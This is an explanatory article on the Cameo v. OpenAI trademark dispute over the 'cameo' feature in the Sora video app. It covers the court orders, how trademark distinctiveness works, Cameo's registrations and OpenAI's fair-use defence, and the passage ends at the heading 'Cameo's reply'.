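# Cameo v. OpenAI: the court order against the name "Cameo" in the Sora video app

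## What are Cameo and Sora's "cameo" feature, and what does a trademark protect?

*Cameo v. OpenAI* is a trademark lawsuit over the name of a feature in Sora, the app for AI-generated video that OpenAI launched in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reported that on 14 February 2026 Eumi K. Lee, a federal judge in Northern California, barred OpenAI from calling anything in Sora "cameo" while the lawsuit proceeds. OpenAI appealed, then shut Sora down and dropped the appeal in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of ‘Cameo’ Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026). That left the order in place without a trial on whether OpenAI had infringed Cameo's trademark.

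### How a Cameo video comes about

Cameo, legally Baron App, Inc., is a Chicago company that has run an online marketplace for celebrity videos since 2017. Cameo's *Plaintiff's Complaint for Trademark Infringement, Trademark Dilution, and Unfair Competition* (2025) describes the service most fully, and Judge Lee drew on that description in her first ruling.

A customer browses a catalogue of thousands of actors, athletes, musicians and internet personalities on the website or phone app, picks one and writes a request. The request might be for a birthday greeting to a friend, an apology on the customer's behalf, a tarot reading or a word-for-word performance of a script. The celebrity records the video, on a phone if they like, and the customer gets a notification when it is ready. The videos are usually upright, to fit a phone screen, and many end up on TikTok or Instagram. Customers commonly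 call them "Cameos", so the same word refers to the company, the service and the videos.

Celebrities set their own prices. Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, has made hundreds of these videos at $1,500 or more each. Cameo told the court that its customers had made "over ten million magical moments", which appears to mean videos.

The company also uses AI. In 2022 it launched Cameo Kids, which sells personalised AI-generated videos of animated characters from franchises such as *Sesame Street* and *PAW Patrol*, and it has since added a chatbot that helps customers search the site. Cameo's human celebrities still record their own messages, so the contrast with Sora's AI-generated videos is limited to Cameo's videos of real people.

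### How Sora's feature worked

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the Sora app on 30 September 2025 for iPhones in the United States and Canada, by invitation only for the first month. The app used Sora 2, a model that turns a written prompt into a short video with sound, and showed the videos in a social feed. Clips lasted ten seconds at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). The cameo feature let users put real people, including themselves, into those clips.

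To do that, a user first made a short recording of their face and voice in the app. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), says the recording verified the user's identity and captured their likeness. Simon Willison (2025), who tried the feature in its first week, wrote that he had to read out a sequence of numbers, a check against people passing off someone else's photo as their own. He then generated a video of himself singing opera at the Royal Albert Hall.

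The user then decided who else could use the likeness. When OpenAI extended the feature to pets and invented characters in late October, Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* listed the permission settings as "Only me", "People I approve", "Mutuals" and "Everyone". Anyone with permission could describe a scene in text, and the model would generate a video with the user's face and voice in it. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users could withdraw access at any time, see every video that included them (even other people's unpublished drafts) and delete any of those videos. They could also set standing instructions, such as having their likeness always wear a fedora.

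OpenAI has edited its launch announcement, which now calls the feature "characters". The original name still appears in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety document published the same day as the announcement, which mentions a "likeness-control cameo feature". Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Lets You Put Yourself in an AI-Generated Video*, wrote the next day that "cameos" were the standout feature. By March 2026, OpenAI was calling it "Sora Characters (formerly known as the cameo feature)" in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

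According to the system card, Sora would block videos of real people, including public figures, unless they had consented by making a cameo. The block did not always work. Cameo notes in its complaint that OpenAI had to change Sora several times after celebrities, or the estates of dead celebrities, objected to videos of them.

Some celebrities "opened" their cameos, letting any user of the app make videos with them. On 9 October 2025 the businessman Mark Cuban announced on X that his were open, and hundreds of users began making videos of him. The same day the boxer and YouTuber Jake Paul, an OpenAI investor, called himself the first "celebrity NIL cameo user" (NIL stands for name, image and likeness). The comedian Ricky Berwick and the streamer Amouranth also opened theirs. Wong, in *OpenAI blocked from using Cameo name for its AI video features*, adds Snoop Dogg to the celebrities who,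 according to Cameo, helped OpenAI promote Sora.

Several of these people already sold videos on Cameo. Berwick had made more than 3,000, Amouranth had been active there since 2021, and Paul was an early user. It is less clear whether Cuban did. Cameo told the court that he was not on its marketplace, but the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Judge Lee's opinion of 21 November, cites the complaint in listing him among those who had offered videos there. If this is an error, it barely affects her point, because she also names Paul, who was on both services.

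Cameo also alleges "on information and belief" that OpenAI recruited celebrities by giving them early access and letting them place advertisements in the videos. Lawyers use this phrase for claims they suspect are true but cannot yet prove. Clips that used Cuban's likeness carried a line promoting Cost Plus Drugs, a company he founded.

A fan who wanted a birthday greeting from Jake Paul could get one from either company, as a short vertical video in which Paul appeared to say what the fan had asked for. On Cameo, Paul would have agreed to the request and recorded the greeting himself, at a price he had set. On Sora, he had recorded himself once, and the software used that recording to generate each new video. At launch, OpenAI let people use Sora for free within limits.

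### What a trademark protects

A trademark, or mark, is a word or sign that identifies which business a product or service comes from. Someone who liked one Cameo video and wants another can use the name to find the same company. The trademark also protects the company, because a competitor could otherwise use the name to benefit from a reputation that Cameo paid to build. Cameo says that people who see its name on a short video expect a personal, one-of-a-kind message from a celebrity. If they come to expect AI-generated clips instead, the name no longer identifies Cameo's service.

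Trademark law protects a product's name but not the idea behind it. Cameo's claims would not have stopped OpenAI from offering the same feature under another name. Cameo suggested in its complaint that OpenAI could have used "virtual likeness" or "avatar", and before suing it had asked OpenAI only to change the name. Celebrities' rights in their faces and voices are a separate matter, and no celebrity is a party to this case.

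A business in the United States can gain some rights in a name by using it in trade. Registering the name with the US Patent and Trademark Office makes those rights easier to enforce. Cameo relies on four registrations, two for the plain word and two for designs that include it. Each covers particular goods and services. The plain-word registrations cover software and a website through which people request personalised video messages from celebrities. They do not give Cameo a general claim to the word "cameo" in fields such as jewellery or film criticism.

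In court, registration mainly shifts the burden of proof. Judge Lee treated Cameo's certificates as *prima facie* evidence that the marks are valid, that Cameo owns them, and that it alone may use them for the listed goods. This means the court accepts these points unless OpenAI disproves them. A registration for a plain word also covers that word in every typeface, colour and size, so writing "cameo" in ordinary lettering did not help OpenAI.

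Cameo says three of the four registrations have become "incontestable", a status that owners can claim after five years of continuous use following registration. An incontestable registration is conclusive evidence that the trademark is valid, while an ordinary one creates only a presumption. A competitor may still use the word in good faith, purely to describe its own goods and not as a brand. Lawyers call this defence classic fair use, and OpenAI raised it.

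To win a claim of infringement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, an owner has to establish three elements, which the Northern District of California took from earlier appeal rulings:

1. The owner has a valid, protectable interest in the mark.
2. The other side used the mark in connection with goods or services.
3. That use is likely to confuse buyers.

In November, Judge Lee found the registrations sufficient for the first element at that stage. On the second, OpenAI did not dispute that it was using the identical word in connection with Sora. Most of her opinion deals with the third element and the fair use defence.

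Cameo can show that OpenAI's use of the name is "likely to confuse" without producing customers who actually made a mistake, though such evidence helps, and without proving that OpenAI meant to mislead anybody. The confusion can be about sponsorship or endorsement as well as about who made the product. For example, a viewer who sees the Sora watermark on a video and knows that OpenAI's software produced it is still confused in the legal sense if they assume that Cameo licensed its name for the feature. It would not be enough for Sora's feature to remind people of Cameo, or to take away its customers by charging less. Competition of that kind is lawful, so Cameo has to tie its complaint to the name.

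Cameo also sued for dilution, which is the weakening of a famous mark's distinctiveness or reputation, even if no one is confused. Judge Lee did not rule on that claim in November because the infringement claim was enough for the order Cameo wanted.

### How a TRO, a preliminary injunction and a final judgment differ

No court has found that OpenAI infringed Cameo's trademark. Both orders against OpenAI rest on a prediction that Cameo would probably prove infringement.

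The first was a temporary restraining order, or TRO, a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing. A judge can sometimes issue one before the other side can respond. Here both companies filed briefs and argued in court first, though they did so quickly and with limited evidence. The Northern District of California's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025) was set to expire at 5 p.m. on 22 December 2025 and required OpenAI to explain before then why a longer ban should not follow. Judge Lee extended the TRO by 45 days because she needed more time to decide, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporary Ban on ‘Cameo’ Branding Extended in IP Suit* (2025).

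The February order is a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the lawsuit proceeds unless a court lifts it earlier. The legal test is substantially the same for both kinds of order. The party requesting the order must normally show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime (harm that money awarded after a trial could not repair), that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

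The two stages differ mostly in the evidence. In November, for example, Judge Lee refused to consider marketing material that Cameo had first submitted in its reply brief, when OpenAI could no longer answer it in writing. She said she would consider it at the next stage and called marketing channels neutral for the time being. Her November findings therefore reflect only the evidence she considered then, and may differ from what she concluded in February with more evidence.

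Parties can ordinarily appeal against a preliminary injunction straight away, but not against a TRO. In December 2025, however, the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, heard an appeal against a TRO in another dispute over a name that OpenAI wanted to use. It relied on an earlier ruling that parties can appeal against a TRO that has the qualities of a preliminary injunction. A TRO that runs for weeks after both sides have argued begins to resemble a preliminary injunction.

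To win a final judgment, Cameo would have to prove infringement, whereas the preliminary injunction required only a good chance of proving it. A final judgment usually comes after a trial, or sooner if the judge concludes that the important facts are not in dispute. Cameo is seeking a permanent injunction and money, including damages and the profits OpenAI made from the name. A preliminary injunction does not award money. Cameo has asked for a jury, which would not be bound by the judge's forecast that Cameo is likely to win. If the jury sided with OpenAI, the ban would ordinarily end with the case.

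## How did the dispute reach a court order?

Cameo won its first order 52 days after OpenAI launched the Sora app. Throughout that time, Cameo wanted OpenAI to rename the feature, and OpenAI refused.

### From the first letter to the lawsuit

On 10 October 2025, the day after Mark Cuban and Jake Paul publicised their Sora cameos, Cameo sent OpenAI a cease-and-desist letter asking it to rename the feature. This date comes from Judge Lee's November order in the Northern District of California, which cites the letter itself, filed as an exhibit by Cameo's lawyer. Some blogs give the wrong date. OpenAI replied on 22 October that it would keep the name. Cameo's chief executive, Steven Galanis, later said that his company had tried to resolve the dispute "amicably", according to Engadget's *OpenAI sued for trademark infringement over Sora's 'Cameo' feature*.

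Cameo sued five OpenAI entities on 28 October, six days after the refusal. OpenAI had announced a corporate restructuring earlier that day, so Cameo explained in a footnote that it was suing the entities then registered to do business in California.

In the complaint, Cameo accuses OpenAI of choosing the name deliberately and then refusing to correct the mistake. It says OpenAI had "a multitude of options" for a name and picked this one to profit from eight years of Cameo's work on its brand. Cameo offers little evidence that the choice was deliberate. It makes the allegation on information and belief and cites no internal document or witness. The October letter proves only that OpenAI knew of the objection from then on. In November, Judge Lee gave OpenAI's intent no weight for either side, because judging it would require a close look at the facts.

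The refusal is easier to establish, since OpenAI's reply is also among the exhibits. Cameo argues that OpenAI could easily have changed the name at that point. Sora was still invitation-only when Cameo sued, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told users to "expect a very high rate of change from us" and promised to fix missteps quickly. OpenAI had also blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. soon after users began making offensive ones. Cameo reasoned that if OpenAI could change what the software generated, it could also change a name.

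Other parts of the complaint have little to do with whether customers would confuse the two products' names. Cameo brings up the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI and accuses it of living by the motto "move fast and break things". Cameo uses these passages to argue that any association with OpenAI would damage Cameo's reputation.

Cameo also describes a Sora video in which an AI-generated Jake Paul says "Cameo is useless now" because Sora can make people say anything. In its complaint, Cameo calls the danger to the company "potentially lethal" and attributes it to both OpenAI's platform and its use of the name. Renaming the feature would address only the use of the name, since Sora could have produced the same video under a different feature name.

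### The six claims and what Cameo asked for

Cameo brought three claims under federal law and three under California law:

1. Infringement of its registered trademarks, under the Lanham Act.
2. False designation of origin and unfair competition, also under the Lanham Act. In plain terms, this means misleading people about who makes or approves a product. It covers names that a business has used but never registered.
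3. Dilution under the Lanham Act. Cameo alleges both "blurring", where a famous name no longer points clearly to one company, and "tarnishment", where an unwelcome association harms the name's reputation.
4. Dilution under California's own statute.
5. Trademark infringement and unfair competition under California common law, which comes from court decisions.
6. Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices under the California Business and Professions Code.

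Apart from the two dilution claims, the listed claims all depend mainly on the same allegation, that OpenAI's use of the name would confuse the public.

Unregistered rights could matter later in the case. Cameo says that years of use have given it rights beyond its registrations, including for custom advertisements and for the AI-generated character videos it sells through Cameo Kids. Those videos are the part of its business most like Sora, at least in how they are made.

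Cameo asked the court to ban OpenAI from using "Cameo", "Cameos" or any imitation in connection with its goods and services, first while the lawsuit was pending and then permanently. Read literally, this request would include ChatGPT, but the ban Judge Lee eventually issued covers only OpenAI's video products. Cameo also wanted OpenAI to file a sworn report, within 30 days of receiving the injunction, explaining how it had complied.

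Cameo does not specify an amount of money in its complaint. It asks for damages, OpenAI's profits from the name, legal fees and interest. It also asks the court to find that OpenAI acted wilfully, to triple the damages, and to add exemplary damages under California law, which are meant to punish. It is unclear how much profit OpenAI would have to hand over. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that its only plan for making money from the app was to eventually let people pay for extra videos when demand was high.

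An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company was reviewing the complaint but disagreed "that anyone can claim exclusive ownership over the word 'cameo'", Engadget reported. That objection does not really answer the infringement claim, which concerns the word only as a name for particular products. It is a better objection to the ban Cameo had requested, which had no such limit.

### The application and the November hearing

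On 30 October, Cameo applied for a temporary restraining order (TRO) so that it would not have to wait for a trial. OpenAI had dropped Sora's invitation requirement the day before, and Cameo had warned in its complaint that the harm would grow once anyone could join.

The court assigned the case to Judge Lee on 31 October, and the two companies agreed to file all their briefs by 10 November. Cameo's lawyer, Timothy Byron, argued that the court had to act immediately "to preserve the status quo", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI, Cameo face off over TRO in trademark fight* (2025). In disputes of this kind, the status quo usually means the last situation before the dispute began. Here that would be a Sora app without the word "cameo", even though OpenAI had been using the name for a month by then.

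The hearing almost certainly took place in San Jose on Friday 14 November, although Judge Lee's order dates it to 18 November. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Inclined to Ban OpenAI's Use of 'Cameo' in Sora Suit* (2025) came out on the 14th and described a hearing that day. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces restraining order over 'cameo' feature, judge says* (2025) also reported a Friday hearing, and appeared on 17 November, a day before the date in the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporarily Blocked From Using 'Cameo' in Sora IP Lawsuit* (2025) gives a third date, 11 November, which conflicts with the outlet's earlier report and was Veterans Day, a federal holiday. The other two dates are probably mistakes, and they don't affect the ruling.

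Judge Lee opened the hearing by saying she was inclined to grant the TRO. The two sides then argued for about an hour, with Margret Caruso of the law firm Quinn Emanuel speaking for OpenAI. At the end, the judge said "my inclinations are still the same", Bloomberg Law reported. She added that she might change her mind when she reread the briefs, and promised an order within a week.

She granted the TRO a week later, on 21 November, with a 16-page opinion explaining why. The TRO, issued by the Northern District of California, also set a schedule that the companies had agreed to. Cameo had until 1 December to produce more evidence, OpenAI had to file its opposition by 5 December, and Cameo could reply by 12 December. A hearing on whether to issue a preliminary injunction was set for 19 December.

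Galanis said that Cameo was "gratified by the court's decision", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI learned the hard way that Cameo trademarked the word 'cameo'* (2025).

### How "cameo" became "Characters"

The TRO applied immediately, but TechCrunch reported that the Sora app still used the word "cameo" on the afternoon of Monday 24 November, three days after the order. OpenAI later renamed the feature "Characters", though the exact day is uncertain.

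OpenAI very likely renamed the feature after the TRO and before the February order. The American Bazaar's report on that order and Tech Digest's *Court orders OpenAI to stop using Cameo name for AI video feature* both say that OpenAI had already changed the name after the TRO. Some accounts, such as *Cameo vs. OpenAI*, a blog post from the trademark-services business Secure Your Trademark, place the change shortly after the February order. That would mean OpenAI left a forbidden name in its app for about twelve weeks, during which Judge Lee held another hearing on the name.

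OpenAI was already using part of the replacement name before the TRO. In late October, when it let users add pets, toys and invented figures to their videos, it called these "character cameos". In its release notes, OpenAI invited people to make "cameos of the characters in your life and imagination", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* (2025). After the TRO, it could keep "character" and drop "cameos".

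The renaming does not seem to have changed how the feature worked. When OpenAI described Characters in March 2026, users still had the main controls over their likeness that the cameo feature had offered at launch.

OpenAI has changed the feature's name in its Sora launch announcement. eWeek's *Sora 2 Lets You Put Yourself in an AI-Generated Video* quotes the Sora team's original wording, "we think cameos will reinforce community". The version now on OpenAI's website says "characters" instead of "cameos" but still carries the original date of 30 September 2025, so a reader who didn't know about the lawsuit would assume that the feature had been called Characters from the start.

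### The extension and the February order

At the hearing on 19 December, Judge Lee said she would not issue a decision before the temporary restraining order expired three days later, according to Bloomberg Law. She extended the order by 45 days.

Forty-five days from 22 December is 5 February, nine days before the reported date of the preliminary injunction. Judge Lee may have extended the TRO a second time, or the companies may have agreed to leave it in place, but the press coverage mentions neither. *Baron App, Inc. d/b/a/ Cameo v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*, the legal news service Law360's list of its reports on the case, has no entry between 6 January, when Law360 covered OpenAI's request to dismiss the dilution claim, and 17 February, when it covered the injunction. There may therefore have been no order in force for those nine days. If so, the gap probably made little practical difference,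 because OpenAI had already switched to the new name.

The date of the February order is also slightly uncertain. On Saturday 14 February, Bloomberg Law reported that Judge Lee had ruled "early Saturday", and The American Bazaar wrote that the court filed the ruling that day. The judge may have signed it on Friday 13 February, since an order can appear on the docket the day after it is signed. The 14th is the safer date to use, as long as it refers to when the ruling became public.

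Galanis called the ruling "a critical victory" for Cameo and for "the integrity of our marketplace", The American Bazaar reported. He also repeated a company saying, "every Cameo is a commercial for the next one". Customers share their videos on social media, and people who enjoy them may order their own. That advertising works less well if people see the same word attached to AI-generated clips from another company, which helps explain why Cameo cared so much about the name.

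As in October, OpenAI disagreed that Cameo could claim exclusive ownership of the word and said it planned to keep fighting the case, according to Tech Digest. That statement is still in circulation, but it is out of date on the injunction. OpenAI appealed the injunction, then moved to drop the appeal on 16 April, Bloomberg Law reported the next day.

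## Can a company claim an ordinary word such as "cameo"?

A company can claim an ordinary word for particular products. The strength of its claim depends largely on how far the word's everyday meaning is from those products.

### The scale from generic to fanciful

American courts place names on a scale that Judge Henry Friendly set out in 1976 in *Abercrombie & Fitch v. Hunting World*, a federal appeals case in New York about the word "safari" on clothes and boots. From weakest to strongest, the categories are:

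1. A generic name is the ordinary word for the product itself, such as "apple" for apples. No seller can own it.
2. A descriptive mark directly states a quality of the product, as "Park 'N Fly" does for airport parking. The law protects it only once the public links it to one seller. Lawyers call that link secondary meaning, or acquired distinctiveness.
3. A suggestive mark hints at the product, but buyers need some imagination to make the connection. "Coppertone" for suntan lotion is a common textbook example. The law treats such a name as distinctive from the start.
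4. An arbitrary mark is an ordinary word that has nothing to do with the product, such as "Apple" for computers.
5. A fanciful mark is an invented word, such as "Kodak".

The scale reflects how much competitors need a word to describe their own products. If one grocer owned "fresh", other grocers would struggle to say what they sell, but nobody needs the word "Kodak" to describe a camera.

A word can also belong in different categories for different goods. Friendly's example was "ivory", which is generic for things made from elephant tusks but arbitrary for soap. "Cameo" is likewise generic for carved jewellery, because it is the ordinary word for a small portrait or scene cut in relief, often from shell or layered stone. It would be arbitrary for shaving cream. According to *CAMEO Trademark*, an entry in Gleanmark's online trademark database, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration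 has held a registration for CAMEO since 1997, covering publications about an emergency-planning system. That registration has remained in place despite Cameo's registrations for celebrity videos.

"Cameo" is harder to classify as a name for celebrity video messages. A famous person appears on video for a minute or so, which is close to the film sense of the word and would make the name descriptive. But a film cameo is a small part in a work that is mostly about other people, while a typical Cameo video consists entirely of the celebrity's appearance. Connecting a film role with a birthday greeting takes some imagination, though not much. The name is therefore close to the line between descriptive and suggestive, and either side could make a fair argument.

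Scholars disagree about how much should depend on the distinction between suggestive and descriptive marks. William Landes and Richard Posner, in *Trademark Law: An Economic Perspective* (1987), defended the scale because competitors lose more when one seller takes a descriptive word out of use. Jake Linford argued in *The False Dichotomy Between Suggestive and Descriptive Trademarks* (2015) that the two categories are too alike to justify treating them so differently, and that owners of suggestive marks should also have to prove public recognition. Under Linford's approach, Cameo would need evidence that people recognise its name as a brand, whether the name was suggestive or descriptive. Under current law, it may be able to rely on a registration instead.

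### Cameo's four registrations

The dates of Cameo's registrations below come from Gleanmark's *BARON APP, INC*, a list of the company's filings.

| Registration | Form | Filed | Registered | Main coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,026,358 | Stylised word | 10 May 2017 | 7 April 2020 | Website for ordering personalised celebrity videos |
| 6,026,359 | Stylised word | 10 May 2017 | 7 April 2020 | Downloadable software for the same purpose |
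| 6,113,018 | Plain word | 14 January 2020 | 28 July 2020 | Website and software, with the chosen celebrity recording the video |
| 6,369,961 | Plain word | 18 September 2020 | 1 June 2021 | Website and software for personalised and promotional celebrity videos, video calls and messaging |

Lawyers call the plain-word registrations standard-character registrations. Judge Lee cited a case in which the Ninth Circuit called the right to a word in any lettering "extremely broad". In that case, the juice company Pom Wonderful used its registration for "POM" against a drink labelled "pŏm". The breadth applies to how the word looks, not to which goods and services the registration covers.

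The trademark office at first refused to register the word. OpenAI gave the court the office's refusal letters from 2017 and 2018, which quoted dictionary definitions of "cameo". The November order does not identify the refused applications, but they were very likely the two that Cameo filed in May 2017, since Gleanmark lists no other Cameo applications for the word from those years.

An examiner who quotes a dictionary is usually arguing that a name merely describes the product. The letters therefore suggest that the office at first thought "cameo" described Cameo's own service, and that helps OpenAI. But the office may have had other objections. When it registered the two marks nearly three years later, their lists of goods and services excluded video mail, some kinds of telephony, and tools for creating and sending text and graphics. Applicants usually accept such exclusions to avoid a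 conflict with someone else's earlier mark, and the exclusions do not make a descriptive name less descriptive. The file for No. 6,026,358 has 55 entries, according to Gleanmark, so the application took some work.

A refusal letter often starts a negotiation. The applicant can narrow the list of goods or argue that the examiner is wrong. It can also use section 2(f) of the Lanham Act, which allows registration of a descriptive name that has acquired distinctiveness in the minds of consumers, according to the law firm Ladas & Parry.

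OpenAI has used that route itself. The trademark office refused to treat "ChatGPT" as inherently distinctive but accepted OpenAI's evidence that the public had come to recognise it as a brand. OpenAI still appealed, hoping to have the name recognised as inherently distinctive. On 4 March 2026 the office's appeal board ruled that it was merely descriptive, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Another firm, Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman, noted that the name could still be registered because of its public recognition. Within a few weeks, OpenAI had lost both this appeal and its argument that "cameo" was descriptive. Its two positions were compatible because they concerned different words and products.

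### Why the judge chose No. 6,369,961

If the trademark office registers a name without asking for proof of public recognition, it has in effect treated the name as distinctive from the start. Courts in the Ninth Circuit accept such a registration as *prima facie* evidence that the mark is valid and at least suggestive. Judge Lee took this rule from a 2021 decision in the software company Ironhawk's lawsuit against Dropbox over the name "SmartSync".

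Judge Lee applied it to registration No. 6,369,961. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its brief that the trademark office "did not require evidence of acquired distinctiveness" for that registration. She concluded that the mark was presumptively suggestive and that OpenAI had not rebutted the evidence "at this stage".

Cameo's complaint describes the other three registrations as incontestable. That status mainly protects a mark's validity, because opponents can no longer attack it as merely descriptive (Milov, 2021). The Supreme Court applied that rule to "Park 'N Fly" in 1985. A descriptive name can be incontestable and still be weak when a court considers how much protection it deserves. Judge Lee did not explain why she passed over these three registrations, but the likely reason is that No. 6,369,961 gave her evidence that the name was more than descriptive.

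Registration No. 6,369,961 was less than four and a half years old when Cameo sued, so it could not yet be incontestable. Opponents generally have five years from registration to seek cancellation on the ground that a name is merely descriptive. The registration turned five on 1 June 2026, so it is now too late for OpenAI to make that challenge if it had not already done so.

The registration also lists a broader range of goods and services than the older plain-word one, No. 6,113,018. The older registration covers ordering a video and having the chosen celebrity record it, which would not describe an AI-generated clip. No. 6,369,961 drops the wording about who records the video, adds "characters" to the people and figures who may appear, and covers software for sending virtual avatars. This brings it closer to what Sora did, although Judge Lee did not rely on the difference. She did not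 need an exact match, because infringement can extend to related goods that a registration does not list.

It is less clear how much the office's approval proves. The filing history, reproduced in Trademarkdir's *CAMEO Trademark*, shows no refusal. The application reached an examiner on 2 February 2021, and the office approved it for publication on 5 February. Cameo already had three registrations for the same word by then, so the examiner may have seen little reason to reopen the question.

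The 2017 and 2018 letters are OpenAI's most obvious evidence against the presumption, because they suggest that the same office once took the opposite view of the same word for a very similar service. Judge Lee discussed the letters under fair use but did not mention them when assessing the mark's strength. A later court could give them more weight, but it would also have to consider that the office changed its position and that an examiner's early objection is not a ruling on the final application.

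### How strong is the name in practice?

A mark's place on the scale is its conceptual strength. Courts also consider commercial strength, meaning how well buyers recognise the name. Judge Lee said that Cameo did not need evidence of this at such an early stage, but found that it had provided enough. She relied on Cameo's claims of thousands of media reports, millions of social media followers and more than 100 million views of its posts in a year. *Time* magazine had also named Cameo one of its "50 Most Genius Companies" in 2018.

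These facts suggest that many people have come across the name, but they do not directly measure what people think it means. Judge Lee did not cite a consumer survey. A survey could ask what people understand by "a cameo" when they see the word beside a short online video. The early refusals would matter much less if most people named the company, while Cameo would depend more heavily on its registration if most thought of a brief film appearance.

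Cameo's name has to be famous for its dilution claims to succeed, but not for its infringement claims, though recognition makes the name stronger as a trademark. An article on the legal publishing site Mondaq describes fame as central to the whole dispute, which is true only of the dilution claims.

Cameo's success could also put its trademark at risk. Cameo says in its complaint that its name "has become synonymous with personalized celebrity videos", as evidence of how well people know the brand. But if the public came to use "cameo" for any such video, whichever company sold it, the word would be generic for that product and lose its protection, as happened to the brand name "Escalator". Opponents can challenge a mark as generic at any time, even if its registration is incontestable. There is no sign that "cameo" has become generic for these videos. People can call a video "a Cameo" and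 still mean one from the company, just as they call a car "a Ford".

### How classic fair use works

Secure Your Trademark describes OpenAI's argument as a "common word" defence, but the law has no defence of that name. OpenAI relied on classic fair use, which Congress wrote into the Lanham Act and which applies even against incontestable marks. It has three elements, and OpenAI must establish all of them:

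1. It used "cameo" otherwise than as a mark, meaning not as a brand.
2. It used the word only to describe its own goods or services.
3. It acted in good faith.

Because Judge Lee had already found that Cameo would probably prove infringement, OpenAI had to show that its defence would probably succeed. OpenAI failed on the second element, and she did not analyse the defence further.

The second element of the defence concerns how the word relates to OpenAI's product, while the earlier question of strength concerned how it relates to Cameo's. A word could be suggestive for celebrity greetings but purely descriptive for a tool that puts people into generated scenes. Judge Lee therefore could not rely on Cameo's registration to reject the defence and needed a separate reason.

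The Ninth Circuit looks at how purely descriptive the use is and whether other words were available. The fair use defence weakens as the word comes closer to being suggestive. Judge Lee took this approach from a 2010 ruling about Victoria's Secret, which had printed "Delicious" across the chest of a tank top. A shoe company that owned the mark sued. "Delicious" is an ordinary word but does not obviously describe a tank top, and the Ninth Circuit decided that a jury should consider the defence.

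### The dictionary definitions

OpenAI argued that it used "cameo" in its dictionary sense, for a feature that creates "short video appearances of people". Judge Lee compared three definitions with the feature and rejected each.

The trademark office had quoted a definition of "cameo" as "a brief appearance of a prominent actor or celebrity", for instance in a single scene of a film. The judge held that this did not describe Sora's feature because users could also add themselves, their friends or their pets. She was right that they could, but a word can describe a product without covering everything the product does. "Bread" describes a bread knife even though the knife also cuts cake. Some of Sora's best-publicised videos showed celebrities, and the definition fits those fairly well.

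Another definition was a short literary or film piece that brings a person, place or event into "delicate or sharp relief". This sense is close to that of the carved jewel. OpenAI did not explain how its feature fitted the definition, and it is hard to see how it could, since a clip of someone flying on a dragon, for example, is not a character study.

OpenAI also offered the verb sense, to "make a brief appearance, as in a film", and told the court that the trademark office had relied on this exact definition. Judge Lee noted that OpenAI had not shown where the definition appeared in the evidence. She added that it would probably not help OpenAI anyway, because the feature was not limited to celebrities or characters making brief appearances in a film.

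That last answer is the least convincing part of her analysis. The definition does not mention celebrities, and the words "as in a film" appear to give an example, not a limit. People also make cameos in television episodes and music videos. If a user adds a friend to one scene of a generated video, "brief appearance" is a natural way to describe the result. A better reason to reject the definition is that OpenAI gave no source for it, though OpenAI could easily fix that with more evidence.

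Judge Lee also considered whether people online now use "cameo" more broadly, for short video appearances by anyone. She suggested that this meaning "may have derived from" Cameo's own mark, because no dictionary definition in the case reflected it. If she is right, OpenAI was relying on a meaning that Cameo helped create. That would be evidence of the brand's strength, but it could also be an early sign that the name is becoming generic.

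The remark is only a hypothesis, because dictionaries often lag behind usage and a missing definition does not show where a meaning came from. A cameo in an online video is similar to a cameo in a television episode, so people could have extended the word without Cameo's help. Examples of the broader sense from before Cameo's launch in 2017 would support OpenAI, while evidence that the sense became common only afterwards, and mostly in discussions of celebrity greetings, would support Cameo.

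In February, Judge Lee again rejected the argument that the word was merely descriptive. She found that "it suggests rather than describes the feature", according to *U.S. court bars OpenAI from using ‘Cameo’* (The American Bazaar and Mehta, 2026). She used the language of the scale, but her finding was about Sora's feature, not Cameo's service.

### OpenAI's best case

OpenAI can argue that "cameo" describes what Sora's feature did, which is a stronger argument than its statement to the press that nobody can own the word. People used "cameo" for a brief appearance on screen long before either company existed, and Sora's feature put people into scenes in very short clips. In one respect the feature fit that meaning better than Cameo's own service did, since a Sora user could make a friend appear in a scene about something else. OpenAI's lawyers used the word this way in their brief, writing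 that users could upload pets or cartoon characters and "cast their cameo appearances in short AI videos".

The *Abercrombie* case also helps OpenAI. Abercrombie & Fitch had incontestable registrations for "Safari" on boots and shoes, but the court still allowed its rival to sell boots under names such as "Camel Safari". It held that the rival used the word to describe the boots' origin and purpose. Fair use can therefore sometimes protect a descriptive word in a product's name.

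OpenAI could also point to *KP Permanent Make-Up v. Lasting Impression*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2004. Both companies sold pigments for permanent make-up. Lasting Impression owned an incontestable registration that included the words "Micro Colors", and KP used "microcolor" on its own products. The Ninth Circuit had ruled that KP could not rely on fair use if buyers were likely to be confused. The Supreme Court held instead that a company raising the defence does not have to prove that confusion is unlikely. A rival's use of a descriptive word can be fair even if it causes some confusion, because a business that picks such a word for its brand accepts that risk.

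Judge Lee found confusion likely, but under *KP Permanent* that finding does not automatically defeat OpenAI's defence. The defence still requires all three elements, and she had already found that OpenAI would probably fail on descriptive use, so her November opinion did not need to cite *KP Permanent* and does not. The Supreme Court also left room for judges to consider how much confusion a use causes when deciding whether it is fair. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 2005, the court treated the degree of confusion as one factor. Serious confusion could therefore still count against OpenAI, even if it proved that its use was descriptive.

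### Cameo's reply

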